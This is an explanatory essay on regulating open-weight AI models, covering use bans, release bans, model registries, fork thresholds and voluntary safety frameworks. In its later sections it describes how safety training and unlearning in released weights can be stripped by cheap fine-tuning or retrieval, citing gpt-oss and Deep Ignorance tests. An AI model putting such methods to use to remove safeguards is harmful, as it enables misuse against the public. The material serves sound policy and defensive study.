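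The duty applies only "to the extent technically feasible". According to the blog post, there are two possible readings. Either this phrase excuses open-weight models from most of the requirement, or publishing them in California has become illegal. The milder reading is more plausible, because SB 1000 has detailed rules for licensees who modify a system, and these would make little sense if nobody could lawfully give them one. But since September hobbyists have needed a lawyer's opinion on the question, which they cannot easily afford.

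### Banning the harmful product

A law can prohibit a use of AI regardless of which model is involved. The EU AI Act's ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into nude ones, began to apply on 2 December 2026. The Act exempts many open source systems from its rules, but not from its outright prohibitions. A company that offers such an app therefore cannot defend itself by pointing to an MIT licence, and the authorities do not need to find out which model the app uses or whether that model is labelled correctly.

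Apps are also easier to find than private users, because they need customers. San Francisco alleged in a lawsuit against the owners of nudification websites that people visited such sites more than 200 million times in the first half of 2024, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Many of those visitors probably could not have set up an image model themselves. Closing a popular site can therefore prevent a lot of harm even though the model behind it remains available.

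The ban does less about people who work alone, because the AI Act places no duties on individuals who use an AI system for purely personal purposes. If someone ran an image generator on a laptop to make a nude picture of a neighbour, the neighbour would have to rely on criminal, privacy or harassment law.

Other laws, such as the US Take It Down Act of 2025, cover the images themselves. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including artificial ones, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. A page that offers a model of a real person but shows only harmless samples may therefore fall outside the Act, as such pages once fell outside Civitai's rules. Hawkins and colleagues criticised this gap in 2025 and wanted regulators to be able to act against people who create or use such models without consent.

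Laws like this work much better for some uses than others. Almost nobody has a good reason to run a nudification app, and its purpose is obvious from its advertising. Cobalt's writing assistant, however, has thousands of innocent customers. A legislature could forbid Dana to impersonate local residents, but it could hardly ban writing assistants to stop Dana.

### Stopping the release

Because copies are hard to control after release, a government might try to prevent the release. It could ban developers from publishing the weights of certain models, or require them to get a licence first. A ban on publishing Heron would have to take effect before Alder uploads it, because a ban imposed a week later would be nearly useless.

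In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted models whose weights were already public. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, because there was little point in restricting them when foreigners could download something better. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

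Governments can control advanced chips and cloud computing more easily than a published file. The chips are physical objects that a few companies make, and cloud providers know their customers and can refuse to serve them. Controls on either can slow the training of a new model or make it expensive to run a very large one for many users, but they have little effect on someone who already runs Heron-Casual at home.

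A trade blacklist, such as the one Moonshot was threatened with, has a similar limit. It mainly restricts what others may sell to the company, and people who had already downloaded Kimi K3 would keep the weights.

A national ban also would not stop foreign releases. If the United States prohibited its developers from publishing weights, Alibaba could still publish Qwen in China, and Americans could still download it. To prevent that, Congress would have to forbid hosting or possessing the files as well, and authorities would have to find copies on private laptops. Supporters of restrictions can reply that even an imperfect ban would help, because few organisations can train a leading model, and keeping the most capable models closed for even a year would give defenders time to prepare. How much time they gained would depend on whether developers in other countries also withheld their weights.

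### Are weights speech?

In the United States, a ban on publishing weights would also face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts considered a comparable question in the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued because he wanted to publish an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that the program's source code was speech, and that the government could not require a licence to publish it while leaving officials so much discretion. The court withdrew the decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the decision never became binding precedent.

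The Second Circuit gave code less protection in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). A hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs, and film studios obtained an order to take it down. The judges agreed that computer code can be speech, but they upheld the order even though copies of the program were already available elsewhere online. They reasoned that the law applied to what the program did when run, not to any idea it expressed, and that the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses.

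A court that followed *Corley* might well accept a narrow ban on publishing weights, such as one covering models that give substantial help with biological weapons. It would be more sceptical of a broad ban that prevented researchers from sharing ordinary language models.

Developers would also be in a weaker position than Bernstein was. Programmers write source code and read one another's, and the Ninth Circuit panel relied on this when it compared code to other forms of expression. Nobody can read Heron's weights, and their lack of a human author would weaken Alder's First Amendment defence as well as its copyright claim. If a court decided that weights are a functional product without a human author, Alder could lose its ability to enforce its licence against Bo and part of its defence against a government that wanted to stop it from publishing Heron.

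## What would a model registry record, and could it cover forks?

A government that does not want to ban Heron could still require Alder to register it. This is much milder than a ban because Alder may publish the model as soon as it has filed the details. If something goes wrong later, an investigator can start from the name and address in the entry. But anyone who has Heron's file can make a new version in an afternoon, so a register that lists only Alder's model would soon miss many of the versions people use.

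People also use "registry" for a hub's catalogue and for technical records distributed with a file, such as digital signatures and bills of materials (lists of a product's components). The table compares these with an official register.

| Record | Who writes it | What it would show about Heron | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub catalogue | The uploader | Name, licence and declared parent | The hub can correct or delete the page |
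| Signature or bill of materials | Whoever signs the file | Whether the file has changed since then, and its listed components | Users can stop trusting the signer |
| Official register | A developer or service provider | Who is responsible, and whatever else the law requires | An authority can impose a penalty |

### What a signed file proves

To sign Heron, Alder would run the file through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing even one weight gives a completely different string. Alder would then sign the string with a secret key and publish a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. If the check succeeds, a downloader knows they have exactly the file Alder signed.

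Alder's signature does not show that Heron is safe, or that anyone has followed its licence. It also stops matching the file as soon as Bo changes the model, for example by fine-tuning or compressing it. Bo can sign Heron-Casual with a different key, or leave it unsigned.

A bill of materials could restore the link. Bo would list Heron, with its hash and licence, and the training conversations as components of Heron-Casual, and Cobalt would list Heron-Casual as a component of its writing assistant. Anyone could then follow the chain back to Alder. But Bo can leave Heron off the list, and a signature only shows that nobody has altered the list since Bo signed it.

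Hubs and large customers could pressure Bo by refusing models without a signed list. Bo might then claim to have trained Heron-Casual from scratch. A signed false statement would at least be easier to act on than an empty field, if someone has linked Bo's key to a real person. Comparing the two models' weights could expose the lie.

### What model cards leave out

Most developers describe their models in a model card, the documentation page on a hub. Chae and colleagues found cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, but only about three quarters of the 500 included fields on safety. More popular models did not have more thorough cards. Developers mostly followed their own house style, with Meta and Google using many more safety terms than Qwen. The study counted these terms to measure whether a card mentions a risk, and did not assess whether the card is useful.

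Two omissions matter most for people further down the chain. Many developers warn in their model cards that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining what they tested or when the safeguards failed. Many also don't name the other models that influenced theirs. If a commercial chatbot had written Bo's training conversations, Heron-Casual might have picked up that chatbot's habits, and Cobalt would have no way to know. Chae and colleagues call this a hidden heritage problem.

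One proposal is for a standard safety card that covers a model's ancestry, the systems that shaped its behaviour, and its known failures under realistic misuse. For later work, the proposal suggests signed cards and hub software that copies a model's ancestry information to its derivatives.

Critics of compulsory disclosure point out that nutrition labels and privacy notices often fail to inform anyone. Chae and colleagues reply that model cards are for technically skilled readers, not ordinary consumers. This reply is more convincing for a large company than for a small firm like Cobalt, which found its model in a search. Chae and colleagues also accept that developers may disclose selectively, and suggest outside audits and checks by hubs. An official register could go further by making someone legally responsible for the information disclosed.

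### The proposal for an official register

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, argued that governments knew only what AI companies chose to tell them. Other industries already have to register, including securities dealers and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

The proposed registry would require a short, confidential filing for models near or slightly above the level of GPT-4. A developer would describe the model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities, but would not hand over the model or the data. Deceptive or inadequate filings would bring substantial penalties, including removal from the registry. The law would also forbid anyone to deploy or use an unregistered model above the threshold, so a model removed from the registry could no longer be used legally.

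McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), including Hadfield, turned this outline into a detailed design in *AI Model Registries*. Under their plan, a developer would have to file before giving the public access to a model that met any of four conditions. The table compares their example thresholds with Heron.

| Measure | Threshold | Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 10²⁶ operations | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
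| Training data | 10¹⁴ tokens | 10¹³ |
| Weights active while running | 10¹² | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Dangerous fields, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks | 10²³ operations, and either training mainly on such data or a demonstrated ability to make such work easier | Enough operations, but no such training or demonstration |

So Alder would probably never have to file. It would have to if someone showed that Heron could help an amateur carry out a cyberattack, but writing fake comments about housing is not on the list.

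An entry would name the developer and give contact details. It would state the model's size, the computation used to train it, and the amount and type of training data, though not where the data came from. The developer would also describe the model's design, hardware, security, intended uses and monitoring after release, and report any safety tests it had run. McKernon and colleagues would not require particular tests, because they thought the science of testing was too immature.

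The entry would also record the licence and whether outsiders can get the weights, training data and source code. McKernon and colleagues wanted this information so that governments could design separate rules for open models. Developers could group similar models into a family with one main entry, but all models in a family would have to be equally open. A company could not add an open-weight version to a closed family's entry, so officials would see the change.

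They could not stop it, however, because the registry would not require developers to get a licence. A developer could register a model and upload its weights the next day. McKernon and colleagues considered this a reasonable start, and thought governments could use what they learned to design stricter rules later.

Only approved officials could read most of an entry. The public could look up whether a model's developer had registered it. These limits would protect trade secrets and information that might help an attacker, but a town investigating how fake comments filled its housing debate would learn almost nothing from the register.

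Developers who failed to file would pay a daily fine or a percentage of their annual turnover. Like Hadfield and colleagues, McKernon and colleagues relied more on customers. A business would have to check that any model above the thresholds was registered, and could be fined if it did not. They did not want to prosecute every member of the public who used a chatbot.

Enforcement would require neither a contract with Alder nor proof of a loss, as with California's AI Transparency Act, so the rule would apply to Cobalt. The weak point is that Cobalt must first work out whether a model is large enough to need an entry. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to give their business customers a guarantee. An established company might do so, but Bo, who gives Heron-Casual away under a nickname, probably would not.

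### China's filing system

China already has a large official register, but it mainly lists services. Article 17 of its 2023 rules on generative AI requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", as translated in ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. A company whose application directly calls a model already on file can use a simpler local procedure called registration.

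The latest totals in the table come from *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The earlier totals come from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
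|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

These figures count filings rather than models. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, analysed more than 6,000 records and found that most developers have one entry for a whole family of models. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share a single entry called "DeepSeek", and updates generally don't appear in the records. These records also include a separate set of filings for algorithms, and a generative AI product needs both kinds of filing (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). A company can also file the same model twice, as Baidu did for the consumer and business versions of its ERNIE chatbot.

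Local governments also affect the totals by paying companies to get models onto the register. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025. Qian suspects that some entries reflect these payments more than technical progress.

The public records show who built a service, where and when. The regulator also requires applications already in use to display the name and number of the filed or registered model behind them, either prominently or on the product's details page. No comparable rule applies to Heron's chain. If Cobalt had to display such a number, the fake comments still wouldn't carry it, but a resident who traced them to Cobalt's writing assistant could find out who was responsible for the service.

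The treatment of open-weight models depends on what a company does with them. Qian counts a fine-tuned open model as newly developed, but groups an unmodified model installed on a company's own computers with applications that call an existing service. AppInChina, a consultancy, is stricter. In its advice to clients, *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*, it expects a full filing to be more likely whenever a company itself runs an open model for the public, whether or not it has changed the weights. Under either reading, Cobalt would probably have to file if it offered its assistant to the Chinese public, because Bo had fine-tuned the model.

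Bo would have no obvious duty to submit a filing, because Bo publishes a file and runs no service. China's national safety standard for generative AI would not obviously cover Bo either, because it applies to service providers, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The filing system also excludes internal company systems and overseas operations.

China has also tried something close to the ban on unregistered models that Hadfield and colleagues proposed. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* describes a technical document that barred companies from offering public services built on another developer's unregistered model. Such a rule would stop a Chinese firm from using a foreign open-weight model in these services if its developer had never filed in China. The draft of the later national standard dropped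 this rule, according to Geopolitechs.

Some Chinese scholars want rules for publishing model weights. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a proposal that Chen Bing of Nankai University made at a meeting in May. Developers would file basic open-source technology with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would generally not release technology that bears on national security. These duties would fall on Alder itself, before it uploaded anything. By August the idea had support among legal scholars and in state media but had not reached legislation. It also would not solve the problem of forks. At the same meeting, Gu Lingyun of Peking University worried that regulators cannot see where weights go after people modify them and pass them on.

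Companies also wait longer in China than they would under McKernon and colleagues' plan. Qian puts the usual time from filing to registration at two to five months, and a developer has to finish the model before applying. A procedure like this would amount to a ban for a hobbyist who changes a model every week.

### The two European registers

An early draft of the EU's AI Act would have put large general-purpose models in a public database, as Hadfield and colleagues noted in 2023. The final law instead creates a database of high-risk systems and separately requires notification for the most capable models.

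The database covers systems according to their use in fields such as education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and migration. McKernon and colleagues describe it as mainly a contact directory, because other parts of the Act set the safety requirements. Anyone will be able to search most entries, but those on law enforcement, migration and border control will go into a section that only authorities can see. The main duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply, so it is too early to judge the database by its entries.

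An open source licence does not exempt a high-risk system from registration. If a school used Heron-Casual to grade exams, the company that supplied the grading system would have to register that system. Cobalt's writing assistant is not a high-risk use, so neither it nor the model behind it would need an entry.

The developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. Publishing the weights does not remove this duty. The Commission must publish a list of such models while protecting trade secrets. Heron is below the threshold, so it would be listed only if the Commission designated it for other reasons.

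### When does a changed model count as new?

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, anyone who modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The new provider has to document only the changes. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk.

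Suppose a developer used 10²⁵ operations to train a model, and someone then trains it further with 10²¹. The further training adds 0.01% to the original computation. That is a large fine-tuning job, enough to train a model of Heron's size on more than five billion tokens, but it would have to be over 3,000 times larger to pass the test.

Bo's changes are smaller still. If the informal conversations contain 10 million tokens, fine-tuning takes about 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷, or 1.8 × 10¹⁸, operations, which is a millionth of the computation used to train Heron. To count as a provider, Bo would need to train Heron on more than three trillion tokens.

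McKernon and colleagues suggest a similar rule for developers who update their own models. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the most capable model in its family by, for example, 20% in size, computation or training data. Otherwise the developer would only report its name. The next table applies the computation threshold to forks, for comparison with the EU's.

| Change | Added computation | Full entry under a 20% rule | New provider in the EU |
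|---|---|---|---|
| Bo's fine-tuning of Heron | 0.0001% | No | No |
| 10²¹ operations on a 10²⁵ model | 0.01% | No | No |
| Further training at a quarter of the original | 25% | Yes | No |
| Cursor's Composer 2, built on Kimi K2.5 | About 300% | Yes | Yes |

The last row uses Cursor's statement that about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base. If that is right, Cursor's own training used three times as much computation as Moonshot's, and Cursor would easily pass the EU's test. Both rules therefore work for a company that uses a lot of computation to rebuild a model.

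These limits work badly for detecting the removal of safeguards, which takes little computation. McKernon and colleagues themselves cite BadLlama, a version of Llama 2 from which researchers easily stripped the safety training. Their plan would also require a full entry after a large rise in a dangerous ability, such as carrying out cyberattacks, but they admit that reliable tests for this do not yet exist. Compression and simple merging involve almost no training, so someone could merge two models into one that behaves quite differently from either and stay far below both limits.

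A register could cover every fork by dropping the size test, but it would then need a very large number of entries. People have made more than 170,000 models from Qwen alone. If developers had to register each one and confirm its details twice a year, as McKernon and colleagues recommend for registered models, officials would receive over 340,000 updates a year about one family, most of them concerning harmless projects.

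A lighter rule could require Bo only to show Heron's registration number on the new model's page, much as Chinese applications show the number of the model they use. Hubs could fill in the number automatically, but only if Bo names Heron as the base model. Copying licence labels automatically has the same weakness.

### The burden on small developers

McKernon and colleagues worried that too much paperwork would slow innovation and overwhelm small firms, so they set the thresholds above the models that existed at the time, asked mainly for information developers already had, and let similar models share an entry. The EU's one-third test similarly spares hobbyists. These choices address that worry, but they leave most forks off the register.

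Another objection is that dishonest developers will not register. Hadfield and colleagues expected this. They thought most developers who registered would mean no harm, and that failure to register would help officials decide whom to investigate. This argument is more convincing for a company that trains a huge model, which requires expensive chips and leaves traces, than for someone who modifies an existing model at home. Officials could easily overlook such a fork, and even if they found it, its absence from the registry would mean little unless the law required registration.

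### Thresholds that age

McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months. If it halves every eight months, developers could match a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in September 2024 with an eighth of that two years later, about 1.3 × 10²⁵, which is far below the threshold.

A threshold based on ability has the opposite problem. Hadfield and colleagues wanted to set theirs near the level of GPT-4, the state of the art in 2023. By Epoch AI's estimate of how far models that hobbyists can run at home lag behind the best models, home-run models had passed that level by August 2025, so an unchanged threshold would have covered them.

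McKernon and colleagues reply that officials should revise the thresholds regularly and replace them with tests of ability once good ones exist. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that revision would be enough. Newer models gain much of their ability from reinforcement learning and from extra computation while answering questions. OpenAI's small o1-mini outperformed many leading models at coding, although it almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

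They also show how hard it is to define training computation. It is unclear whether a developer should count the computation used in a failed training run, or the computation another model used to generate the training data. Companies would have a reason to choose whichever answer kept them below the limit. The EU's test for modifiers raises this problem twice, because it needs one figure for the original model and another for the changes.

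### Registering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the rules on the company. Their sample text covers any person or organisation that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI, though they stress that the figure is only an illustration. Companies change more slowly than models, and legislators can follow their spending without understanding each new training method.

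They compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become dangerous overnight if the bank's own procedures fail. A developer might release only well-behaved models and still let a foreign government steal its most important research. A model registry would have no place to record that weakness, but company-wide rules could cover it. Such rules could also cover a small but powerful model that fell below every size threshold.

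This approach would spare start-ups and let a limited number of officials focus on the companies with the most advanced systems. A government could learn a great deal about a large company before it released any weights, but the approach would be much less useful for tracking those weights afterwards. Under the sample text, Alder would be covered only if it spent more than $1 billion in a year, however many people had downloaded Heron, and Bo would not be covered even after removing every safeguard.

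## What do voluntary safety frameworks promise for open releases, and are the promises kept?

Developers' own safety frameworks, like the company-wide rules that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, have most of their effect before release. Alder's framework would bind nobody else in Heron's chain, but it would affect every fork, because Bo can only start from a model that Alder has decided to publish.

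### From a risk threshold to a release decision

Under most frameworks, the developer picks a few severe dangers and decides how much help from a model would be too much for each. It then tests the model, adds safeguards if the results are worrying, and decides whether to release it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, tracks three fields: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves AI. In biology, a model has "High" capability if it could give novices meaningful extra help in making a known biological threat (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

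A developer may still release a closed model that might have reached such a threshold. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a new model that, as far as they could tell from tests, might help someone make a biological weapon. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how they responded with tighter security, limits on use and real-time monitoring. These protections depend on the developer running the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that attackers could retrain an open-weight model "without the possibility for OpenAI to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access".

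A developer who plans to publish weights therefore has to test the model that an attacker could make from them. Suppose Alder promises not to publish any model that can solve more than 60 of 100 hacking exercises, and tests three versions of Heron. The scores are invented.

| Version of Heron | Exercises solved | Whose use it represents |
|---|---|---|
| As Alder would publish it | 35% | Someone who runs the file unchanged |
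| With its refusals trained out | 52% | A hobbyist like Bo |
| With its refusals trained out and extra training in hacking | 58% | A well-funded attacker |

If Alder kept Heron on its own servers, the 35% might be the most relevant figure. For an open release, the most relevant figure is the 58%, which is uncomfortably close to the limit. With 100 exercises, the typical error is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, so Heron's true rate could easily be above 60%. Using four times as many exercises would halve the error. Attackers may also find better training methods next year, and by then Alder will be unable to do anything about the released copies.

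### What developers have promised

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and others joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, the signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, to define the risks they would consider "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy models that exceed the limits they set. They did not have to agree on what the limits should be. The commitments are not law, and AGORA, a catalogue of AI policy documents, lists them as proposed by the private sector in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

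The Seoul text has no separate rule for open release. It mentions weights only where companies commit to protecting those that are proprietary and unreleased. A signatory that publishes its weights has to decide for itself how the promise applies.

Partnership on AI's more specific guidance advises developers of the most advanced models to begin with restricted access and a gradual rollout, and to consider open release only after they have shown that they can manage the risks. This would give Alder a few months to see how people use Heron while it could still withdraw the model. But people using a monitored service cannot retrain the weights as they like, so a trial period without incidents would reveal little about what Bo might do.

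The February 2025 version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework sorts models by how much they would contribute to a catastrophe such as a large cyberattack or a biological attack. Meta would release a model whose risk it judged moderate, keep a high-risk model inside the company until it had reduced the risk, and stop developing a critical-risk model. These rules apply whether or not Meta publishes the weights, although a safeguard that makes a closed model acceptable might not be enough for an open one.

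Moonshot was not among the sixteen companies in Seoul. When it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier" of hacking ability (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*).

Meta compares its models with a fixed level of danger, while Moonshot's aim depends on what other models can already do. OpenAI used both standards for gpt-oss.

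### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI released two gpt-oss models in August 2025, the larger with about 117 billion weights. Before the release, its researchers retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and more than a million dollars for computing, but who could not have built such a model from scratch.

Wallace and colleagues began by rewarding the model for answering dangerous requests. It soon refused almost none of them, and its general abilities barely suffered. For biology, they then trained it on specialist material and taught it to use a web browser better. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges. The table summarises the results that they and OpenAI reported.

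| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the retraining | Large gains on several tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Little change |
| Compared with OpenAI's closed model o3 | Worse on most tests, one point better on one | About 3 points worse on professional-level challenges |
| Weakest result | Worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Completed no simulated network attack without hints, and neither did any other model |

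OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below its High threshold, so it concluded that even the retrained gpt-oss was below it too.

Outside experts reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers labelled urgent. For example, it added a new test of laboratory problem-solving. The reviewers improved the work, but OpenAI decided which advice to follow and whether to release the model.

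This testing is unusually thorough. Wallace and colleagues point out that other developers had mostly reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about what the model could do after brief retraining. They also admit that they may have underestimated the danger, because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not put back the biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

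### Compared with what?

OpenAI also considered whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download. It first compared the model mainly with a version of DeepSeek's R1, then added Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi K2 when they were released during testing. It found that at least one existing open model came close to the retrained gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, and concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the field.

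The comparison probably overstated the danger of gpt-oss relative to its rivals, because OpenAI did not retrain the other models in the same way. Still, two competitors had made the release easier to justify by publishing their own models a few weeks earlier.

If every developer reasons like this, the danger can grow through a series of small steps. Suppose the best open model scores 40% on a test, and experts agree that 60% would be unacceptable. If each new release adds three points, which its developer considers too few to matter, the seventh reaches 61%. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers also consider the absolute risk. They expect that even small open models may reach OpenAI's High threshold if progress continues, and that developers will then need new kinds of protection.

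### Moonshot and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, before its weights were public (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In tests based on a component of the Chrome browser, K3 never gained the ability to run its own code, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 of 41 tasks on average. But K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, according to TechInformed. The institutes could only advise Moonshot, because neither is a regulator, and Moonshot went on to release the weights.

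Moonshot was more cautious with K3.1 Pro. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, but tried to preserve general coding skills. To measure the effect, it trained a similar version without these cuts and tested both on finding and exploiting software flaws. The scores in the table come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

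| Model | Moonshot's hacking test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%. It still scored 47.7 points higher than K3, but it would have scored 57.2 points higher without the cuts, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

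The cuts did move K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it, so on this test the release gave an attacker little that DeepSeek had not already provided. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, describes a less reassuring test on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out an attack in many steps. K3.1 Pro matched a closed model that Anthropic had released in June. It was the first open-weight model to do so, though neither model completed the hardest range.

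Moonshot appears to have kept its promise as worded, because stronger closed models already existed. But the promise is weak, because it allows a developer to release a model with any hacking ability that a closed model already has, even if nobody has ever been able to use that ability without supervision. Anthropic can monitor its models' users and close their accounts, while Moonshot cannot do this for people who download K3.1 Pro.

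Moonshot also argues that open models improve security by helping more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. This benefit is real, and the cuts reduce it, because defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it. In July, AISI estimated that open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, and it thinks the gap has broadly held since. Defenders have that long to use the closed models before attackers get similar abilities without supervision.

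### What a fork inherits

A change made in training has a major advantage over a licence because it is copied with the weights, while the licence is a separate text that Bo can forget to include. If Alder trained Heron without any material on hacking, Heron-Casual would also lack that knowledge, even if Bo uploaded it with an MIT label and erased Heron's name. Cobalt's copy would have the same gap, even though nobody at Cobalt had heard of the change.

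Neither compressing Heron nor fine-tuning it on informal conversations would restore the missing knowledge. Merging it with an unfiltered model or deliberately retraining it might restore some of that knowledge, and the important question is how much retraining that takes.

Protections that developers add at the end of training are easy to remove. Some researchers have tried "unlearning", which means training a finished model to lose dangerous knowledge. Bengio and colleagues cite studies that reversed unlearning by fine-tuning the model on fewer than 100 examples, so the training had apparently only suppressed the knowledge.

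In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model is harder to corrupt if it was never trained on dangerous material. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on all of the text. For others, they removed documents containing at least two terms associated with biological threats, about 8% of those in the main stage of training. A more selective version used a second program to keep harmless documents that would otherwise have been removed from the later stage. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but much worse on questions about biological threats.

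The researchers then attacked the models by training them on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on that subject. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as earlier protections had withstood. They also still lacked knowledge of the subject after the same amount of training on ordinary encyclopedia articles. One of the best protections added after training quickly stopped working when tested with the same harmless articles, so someone like Bo could remove that kind of safeguard without meaning to.

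Even so, the attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which someone could rent for roughly $100, and used about 0.06% as much text as the original training. The experiment is good evidence that filtering can stop a hobbyist, but it does not show what would happen if someone spent the million dollars that OpenAI allowed its hypothetical attacker.

Another weakness of filtering is that the model can still use information it is given later. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could use a passage containing the answer to a question, so an attacker could connect the model to a search engine. They reply that if the information is easy to find, the attacker could read it without a model. They also combined filtering with a protection that makes the model bad at using such passages. This worked when the model was only given passages, but none of the defences they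 tested withstood passages and fine-tuning together.

It is unclear how far these results apply to large models. O'Brien and colleagues measured factual knowledge with multiple-choice and similar questions, and their models were tiny compared with Kimi K3.1 Pro. OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It roughly halved the text from several biological datasets, but the model did about as well on biology tests as another OpenAI model trained without that reduction. One plausible explanation is that a model can learn a fact from half the documents that mention it, so a developer would have to remove nearly all of them.

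Moonshot's cuts may be less durable than those in *Deep Ignorance*. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers from K3.1 Pro's size that it has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, whatever K3 learned about hacking from its original training text is probably still in the weights. A model that solves 81% of the tasks also has most of the relevant skills already, so an attacker would be improving an existing ability. The published scores compare the two versions as Moonshot trained them, and do not measure how much hostile retraining would close the gap.

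Developers cannot filter out some abilities without ruining the model. Alder could remove texts about viruses from Heron's training data, but Dana's three hundred comments required only the ability to write like different people, and Cobalt's customers pay for that same ability. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems to work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text.

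### Do companies keep their promises?

Four leading developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in 2023 to let governments test their models before release. By April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

The Seoul signatories were supposed to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. The number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues counted twelve, fewer than the sixteen original signatories.

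Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) made a more detailed assessment in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They graded sixteen companies on what each had publicly disclosed about eight promises that companies had made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Scores were lowest for protecting unreleased weights from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

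A company that scored zero may have had good security but kept the details private. The researchers could not tell such a company from one that left its weights unprotected. They recommend that companies publish evidence that outsiders can verify. Theft also matters for open release, because a thief can publish stolen weights without the developer's consent.

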